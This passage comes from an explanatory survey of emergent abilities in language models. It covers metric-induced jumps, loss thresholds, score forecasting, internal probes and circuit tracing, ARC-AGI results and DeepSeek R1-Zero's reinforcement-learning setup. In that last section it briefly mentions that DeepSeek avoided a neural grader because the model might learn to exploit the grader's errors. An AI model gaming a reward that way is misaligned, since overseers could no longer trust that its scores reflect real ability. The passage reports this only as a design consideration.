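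The same reasoning makes GPT-3's improvement on three-digit addition look less dramatic. Its scores were 1%, 8% and 80% at about 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If every answer had four digits and errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be the fourth root of the score, or 32%, 53% and 95%. By this rough estimate, accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points for each doubling in size between the first two models and by about 11 between the second and third, so progress slowed over the interval where the score rose most.

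### The BIG-Bench survey and the vision experiments

If the metric causes the jumps, they should cluster under certain metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of jumps that Jason Wei marked by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One gives a point only if the model's output exactly matches the correct text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues do not compare the 92% with how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics, which makes it harder to interpret.

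Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object to how the survey identified jumps. The survey divided a model family's total improvement by the typical change from one model to the next and, by their account, counted a jump only if the result was above 100. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the typical change is 10, so the result is 8.5. Many people would call that a jump, but the survey wouldn't have counted it. This criticism doesn't affect the hand-marked list.

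Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA's public outputs to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which performance had jumped with model size. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. A transformer that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when it got a point only for classifying several in a row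 correctly.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the reported jumps. The paper leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities and that some appear abruptly. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

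### Replies to the mirage argument

One reply is that for many purposes an answer is useful only if all of it is correct. A bank cannot use a sum with one wrong digit, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Boaz Barak, whose experiments with secret bit positions had found hidden progress behind a flat curve, compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023). The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are accurate, but the second is the useful one if the athlete needs to clear the hurdle.

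Barak also argues that a smooth curve that researchers find after the fact doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the result. Schaeffer and colleagues could find a smooth measure for addition because everyone knows that a sum consists of digits. For a harder problem, people often don't know what the parts are until someone has solved it. Barak concludes that developers might forecast a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

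Smooth metrics can also be misleading. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2,724 to 4,237 + 5,487. The correct answer is 9,724, so the model is off by 7,000, but the edit distance is only one token. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of how well a model understands quantity. It does show that a model gets some digits right before it gets whole answers right, which is all the mirage argument requires for this task.

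Some jumps remain when the metric changes. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had already found tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, where scores jumped even when answers received partial credit. Zhao and colleagues still found a split between their successful and failed models when they measured loss. In Quanta Magazine's coverage of the dispute (2024), outside researchers also said that changing the metric had not explained emergence away altogether.

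Berti and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed two collections of open models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp rise with size on any of twelve benchmarks. This is good evidence that models do not all acquire these abilities at the same size. It is weaker evidence against jumps within a single family, because the average would still rise gradually if different families jumped at different sizes.

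### Prompts and mixtures of questions

A jump may also reflect the prompt. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Lu and colleagues (2023) on 22 tasks, with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks, one on grammar and one on memory for facts. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergence of many abilities came from in-context learning. Later models solve hard problems without examples, so the result applies to models of that period. But it shows why readers can't tell from a graph made with one style of prompt whether a model has gained a particular skill or become better at using prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends comparing results with no examples, with several examples and with instructions only.

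Mixing easy and hard questions can also create a threshold. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of each:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Medium | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Large | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The medium model was better than the small one at the easy questions but worse at the hard ones, perhaps because it had learned enough to choose a plausible wrong answer. These changes cancelled out in the average, so the ability seemed to appear only after the medium model. Berti and colleagues note that such opposing trends have made performance look stagnant in real benchmarks.

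### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved during training on twelve benchmarks. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one.

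On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, scored close to chance on all four.

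Du and colleagues also checked MMLU and C-Eval with smooth metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat above the threshold and rose below it. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved even before the threshold, which might seem to support the mirage argument. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

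(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the models scored no better than this. They were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. A smooth metric can thus improve for reasons unrelated to the ability researchers want to measure.

This is the best evidence from ordinary language models that a threshold can be more than an artefact of scoring. However, the curve bent rather than jumped, with scores rising gradually as loss fell below 2.2. Learning the multiple-choice format is unlikely to explain the bend, because another multiple-choice benchmark, RACE, improved smoothly, and GSM8K requires a written answer. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests were harder than the others. They did not look for a mechanism inside the models.

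The figure of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of text, so it can't be compared with the losses OpenAI published in 2026. Loss may also be a poor guide to ability when the training data changes. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

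Developers can predict a model's loss more reliably than its exam scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to trace where the predictability disappears between the two.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of the three wrong options 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them 0.5 and the other two 0.05 each. A forecaster who knew that the correct option would get 0.4 still couldn't predict the answer without knowing how the model would divide the remaining 0.6.

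For about 90% of the questions on one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. This fell to about 40% of questions when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score didn't restore it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily help either. A small shift in probability towards one wrong option can change the model's answer, even though a large shift between two unlikely options would not.

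Smooth improvement in the measure underlying a score is therefore not enough to forecast the score well. Some of what looked like mysterious emergence may have seemed so only because researchers didn't know how much probability larger models would assign to each wrong answer.

### Predicting scores from compute

Researchers at Apple had more success by fitting the score directly to training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

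−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

If each tenfold increase in compute halved the left side, a model that scores 0.01% would improve to 1%, then 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. On a test of a hundred questions, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, though a smooth formula describes the rise.

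The ten-token example leads to the same formula. If the loss on each token falls as a power of compute, the negative log of the chance that all ten are right is ten times that loss, so it falls as the same power. A longer answer increases A and leaves α unchanged. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data, so its fit gives some support to the mirage argument on the benchmarks they used.

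They ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss was less accurate, because the errors from the two steps compounded.

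Their runs covered a modest range of compute, and the largest used roughly an eighth as much as GPT-3. More importantly for claims about emergence, they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because results closer to chance were too noisy. The method can predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but they did not test it on abilities that hadn't appeared yet.

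All the models also came from one controlled set of experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that simple power laws often work under such conditions but frequently fail for models trained in different ways by different developers. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that scores on some tasks level off or even fall as models grow. Instead of using a fixed formula, they therefore trained a neural network on the records of open models to predict how a score would continue. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for the usual S-shaped curve. The network can predict a score well even if nobody knows why the score changes.

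### Predicting an ability from models that seem to lack it

An ability is harder to predict from models that all score near zero. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned such models on examples of the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than before, and with more examples it appeared in weaker models still. By fitting a curve to the effect of different amounts of data, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to do the task from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning.

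As with few-shot learning, this weakens the claim that the ability belongs to a new range of problems, because a smaller model can gain it with a little training.

The newest method is to give models hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues showed models part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some words hidden. They tested Delphi, a series of base models trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute, on GSM8K. Without hints, the models scored near zero up to 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. The hints revealed differences among models trained with about a thousandth of the compute at which the ability had seemed to begin.

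In their formula, hints and compute work in much the same way. Leaving out its upper and lower limits, it is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The β values are fitted constants. A given amount of extra help is therefore worth the same multiple of compute to a small model as to a large one. The researchers fit this to small models at many levels of H, then set H to zero and C to the size of the model they want to predict.

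The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, scored 25.9%. A forecast based only on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs came within 3 points of that score, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. This forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the most extreme case, the ordinary method used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on a mathematics competition. It scored 12%, and the prediction with hints was 3 points off.

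The researchers reworded solutions where necessary to keep the answer out of the hints. Their method also did better than one that gave models the correct answer at random, which suggests that the hints did more than give away the answer. Chance still affected the forecasts. For Delphi, the forecasts that used the stronger model had an average error of 3.3 points with several training runs at most sizes, but 10.2 points with one run per size. Delphi was also the only one of the five families whose developers had designed it for comparing sizes.

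These results make it harder to argue that an ability is unpredictable merely because small models score zero on it. They don't solve Barak's problem, though. The method requires giving a model part of a known solution, so it can't be used on problems that no one has solved, where a new level of cognition would be most interesting.

### Sharp jumps in memory

Even a sharp jump that appears under every metric may not involve a new kind of thinking. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. When that share was below a threshold, a model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times; it began to memorise them only above the threshold. A similar threshold appeared as model size increased. Both thresholds were visible in the loss, so the scoring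 rule had not created them.

Gu and colleagues attribute this jump to how a model divides its limited capacity. While the model is small or the biographies are rare, it can lower its loss more by learning other things. Once learning the biographies would lower the loss more, it starts storing them. The jump is real and has a plausible cause, but the model is only memorising facts about invented people.

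A new mechanism can also form while scores stay flat, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' network. A graph of scores against size shows the size at which performance improves, but not whether the model has started solving problems in a new way. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have begun to find evidence of the mechanisms behind a few abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

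## Tests of what models have learned internally and how far it transfers

Researchers look for a new mechanism in two main ways. Some examine the numbers inside a network while it works, and others change the task, as Fagot and colleagues did with the baboons' displays. The results of the two approaches seem at first to contradict each other.

### A board inside a move predictor

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a new disc flips any line of opposing discs it encloses. The training data contained only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and no description of the rules or the board. The network still learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, although Othello has far too many possible move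 sequences to memorise.

After each move, each of the network's eight layers holds 512 numbers. Li's team trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on about 2% of squares, compared with about 25% when the network had random weights.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves then fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, which the network could not have seen in training.

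The probes were complex enough that they may have computed part of the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Simpler probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activations, had failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The earlier probes were trained to label each disc black or white, but the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a weighted sum is enough to read that. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and recovered the board from them with up to 99% accuracy.

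This comes close to what Krakauer and colleagues asked for, a compact set of internal variables that predicts what the model will do. But it covers only one game, and the network was trained on nothing else.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for mechanisms in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a place or a type of sum. They then traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer. They call this circuit tracing.

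In the best-known example, the model had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. The researchers had expected something like word-by-word writing, with the model choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

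When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", though this no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, at least over a single line of verse, although Bachmann and Nagarajan had suspected that next-token training would fail to teach this kind of planning. The model had been through post-training as well as next-token training, so the experiment doesn't show which stage taught it to plan. It also doesn't show how common such plans are, since circuit tracing gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

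### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model may contain a useful mechanism but fail to apply it to anything new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits as well as Kepler had also learned Newton's laws. Kepler could predict orbits very precisely from their geometry, but Newton's laws also explained forces and applied to problems that had nothing to do with orbits.

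They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets as tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows from the masses and the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The force predictions were poor. The researchers took the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. It found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave the true masses and positions to a simple statistical method, the same program found Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

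A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the model may not be able to infer the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test system in the training data. Within one system, the masses stay fixed and only the distance changes.

Their more general test is the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some ways of generalising over others when the data allow many. In Othello, the probe works like this:

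1. Give every distinct board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Ask the model to label other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A model that relies on board positions should give the same label to every order that leads to the same board, and should not consistently give the same label to different boards. The researchers score both tendencies on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). They need both scores because a model that gave everything the same label would do perfectly on the first and be uninformative on the second. A board whose label the model has not seen usually has no right answer, so the probe measures the pattern of the model's guesses rather than their accuracy.

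The Othello transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalise based on the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that this can be consistent with the board that Li's team found, because many different boards allow exactly the same next moves, and a model that only has to predict legal moves does not need to distinguish them. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, the result often had discs in the wrong places but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. In the labelling test, too, the models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as identical.

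Pretraining still helped with new tasks. When the researchers trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the one pretrained to predict moves was right 96% of the time and the one without pretraining 75%. The pretrained network had information about the board that further training could use, but it didn't rely on the board when it had to generalise from a hundred examples.

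### Whether better prediction leads to the deeper law

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure on orbits to how Vafa's team had turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code. The network so had to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of positions, it could not work out distances, let alone forces.

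Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so it would learn to recover from its own small errors. Predictions became more accurate, but Newton's law still didn't appear. It appeared only when they also limited the network to the last two positions, which is all that Newton's laws require. The table shows how well they could read two kinds of quantity from inside the network, where 1 is perfect:

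| Positions the network could see | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network in effect fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued along it, as Kepler might have done, whereas with only two positions it computed the force.

The ellipse method also predicted better, because it was less sensitive to noise. This counts against the argument that a model must discover the deeper explanation to keep lowering its loss. Every orbit in the data was an ellipse, so the narrower method worked better. Training on more varied motion, such as three stars pulling on each other, might have favoured Newton's method, because ellipses would not have fitted. The breadth of the training data therefore matters here, as it did in the path-star experiments.

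Neither result applies directly to large language models, which have read Newton's laws in thousands of textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five orbits, with the true force for ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to recognise that they needed a law they could easily have recited.

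### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this kind of recognition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should not help much. This design follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

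For years the design worked as intended. Scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted by the software developer Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

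*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that OpenAI had trained the tested o3 on the public set of ARC puzzles. Its training had therefore included puzzles in the same format as the test, though not the test puzzles themselves. The report also notes that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

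ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles of the same type. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

A score on these puzzles is weak evidence of how a system solves them. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules and solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time for each. Faisal mentions a network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36%. Frieder's entry, one of the leading ones in 2026, scored 87% with an open language model whose agents wrote and tested small programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*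 (Frieder, 2026) attributes that result to many separate design and training choices rather than to any single component.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of colours and a set of possible actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people who are new to the game.

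In the spring, the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common type of failure, which ARC Prize calls "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. The orbit model similarly predicted the next step correctly without learning the underlying law.

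By the autumn, several models had nearly perfect scores. These are some of the figures in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

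Success on the first two versions did not guarantee success on the third. Much of the apparently sharp rise from 7.8% to nearly 100% in two months came from a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information it can retain. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. An alternative keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the top version of GPT-6, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the alternative.

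OpenAI had already found that these two settings tripled GPT-5.6's score, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It had investigated because it seemed odd that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, but could barely play simple puzzle games.

In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 write the rules of each game as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves, all without changing the models' weights. Their 99% is not comparable with the official scores, because they used the public games, replayed those with low scores using a second model, and kept the better result. It does suggest that the models had most of the necessary ability before it appeared in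 the official scores, much as Nanda and colleagues' network had formed its method for addition before its test score jumped.

With the standard harness, the best score rose from under 1% in spring to 62.7% in September, and Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 by early December, so the harness doesn't explain all of the improvement. The models also began to behave differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to keep track of objects and plans.

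Astra's most striking result is that, with the alternative harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. By Chollet's measure, this efficiency is stronger evidence than any score for completing a task, though the comparison counts only experience within the game, not the enormous amount of text and practice that came before.

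ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim it is AGI, since the games are small and follow fixed rules. ARC Prize plans to release its next test, which will require new ideas, in early 2027.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models had a basic weakness. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The other three puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks and getting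 pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both scored zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, though they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about 100 moves right in the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. The Apple team suspected that it had seen fewer river-crossing puzzles of that size in training.

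The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen with Claude Opus credited as co-author, objected to the tests. A full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, more than the models could write within their limit. Apple had also marked the models wrong for not solving some river puzzles that have no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. The models were able to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks when Lawsen asked for one.

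The objection about the river puzzles is decisive. The objection about length is only partly right, because the models were already failing at ten disks, where the 1,023-move solution would take perhaps 10,000 of the 64,000 tokens Apple allowed. The scoring probably matters more, because errors accumulate as in LeCun's argument. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes all 1,023 correctly 36% of the time, and a model that gets each move right 99% of the time almost never does. The collapse to zero may therefore not reflect any change in how the model reasons.

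*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of Apple's tests with corrections. A model could solve river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when it worked in stages, so part of Apple's finding held.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had a small OpenAI model solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and had a program compare several answers before accepting each move. This shows that a model can carry out a long solution when a program catches its errors, but the model didn't have to plan the solution. Proofs of open conjectures are better evidence of how later models reason, because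 they show that models can now sustain long arguments, whether or not they can also write out thousands of moves without an error.

### What an internal sign of a new level would look like

Interventions give the firmest evidence that a mechanism exists, because researchers change it and see the behaviour change. They don't show how widely the model uses it. Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, for example, but it may still be unable to plan a proof. Tests of transfer cover a wider range of tasks, but a failure is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6's weak game scores came largely from a memory setting, and some of Apple's puzzles were impossible to solve. Success is also ambiguous when a program with no neural network can solve some of the same puzzles.

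A new level of cognition should show up in both kinds of test. Suppose an older model uses three unrelated sets of circuits to keep track of a board game, plan a verse and search for a proof, while a newer model uses one set for all three. Researchers could look for the shared circuits in one domain, alter them, and check whether performance changes as predicted in the other two. They could then use something like the inductive-bias probe to see whether the newer model learns a fourth, unfamiliar task from fewer examples than the older one. If it did, and the older model had no such shared circuits, it would be hard to describe the difference between the models as merely a higher score.

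Anthropic's circuit work includes partial examples of mechanisms that serve many kinds of text. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active both in ordinary sums and when the model seemed to be working out a journal's publication year from its volume number. Induction heads are another such mechanism.

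None of this shows that a single reasoning mechanism has replaced separate ones in mathematics, games and language. Sharing between languages also seems to be a matter of degree. Research that Vafa and colleagues cite found that networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic relied on large collections of separate rules of thumb.

The most interesting models to examine are closed, so only their developers can trace their circuits. But Frieder's system scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 using an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, without training it on the test games. Outside researchers could therefore test whether a model that learns unfamiliar games uses the same circuits to form and reject hypotheses in a game as in a mathematics problem.

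## Whether reasoning training added something new or drew out what was there

Reasoning models, which laboratories began releasing in late 2024, are the best-documented candidate so far for a change in kind. DeepSeek published its training method, and outside researchers could compare open reasoning models with their base models. The release of reasoning models also roughly coincided with faster growth in a broad capability index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to April 2024.

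People disagree about whether reinforcement learning gave these models a new ability or taught them to use one they already had from pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, leans towards the second view. He describes OpenAI's early work in 2023 as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form chains of thought, the written steps that lead to an answer.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

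R1-Zero is the simplest case, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning straight to a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, but gave no examples of good reasoning. Each training step then had four parts:

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 separate answers to each, including the reasoning.
2. A program gave each answer one reward for a correct result and another for the right format.
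3. For each question, the program worked out how far each answer's reward was above or below the average of the 16.
4. It adjusted the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.

The comparison in the third part uses the formula

A = (reward − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and count only the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, none scores above the mean, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

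This is the main reason to suspect that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a base model already does occasionally. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is 0.16%.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without labelling which steps in its reasoning were good. It left out human examples because it suspected that they would limit what the model explored. It also avoided using a neural network to grade the answers, since the model might have learned to exploit that network's errors. Over 10,400 training steps, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, and patterns that tended to lead to correct ones became more common.

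During training, the score of DeepSeek's model on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew longer throughout training, although no reward depended on length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes that it is having an "aha moment" and starts again.

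DeepSeek regards this as a distinct change in how the model reasoned. But accuracy and answer length jumped most clearly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so at least part of the jump came from the new limit.

There is a stronger case that R1-Zero learned in a new way. In pretraining, a model learns to match existing text, whereas in reasoning training R1-Zero learned from the results of its own attempts. This applies only to training, because the finished model's weights are fixed and it doesn't keep learning this way when people use it.

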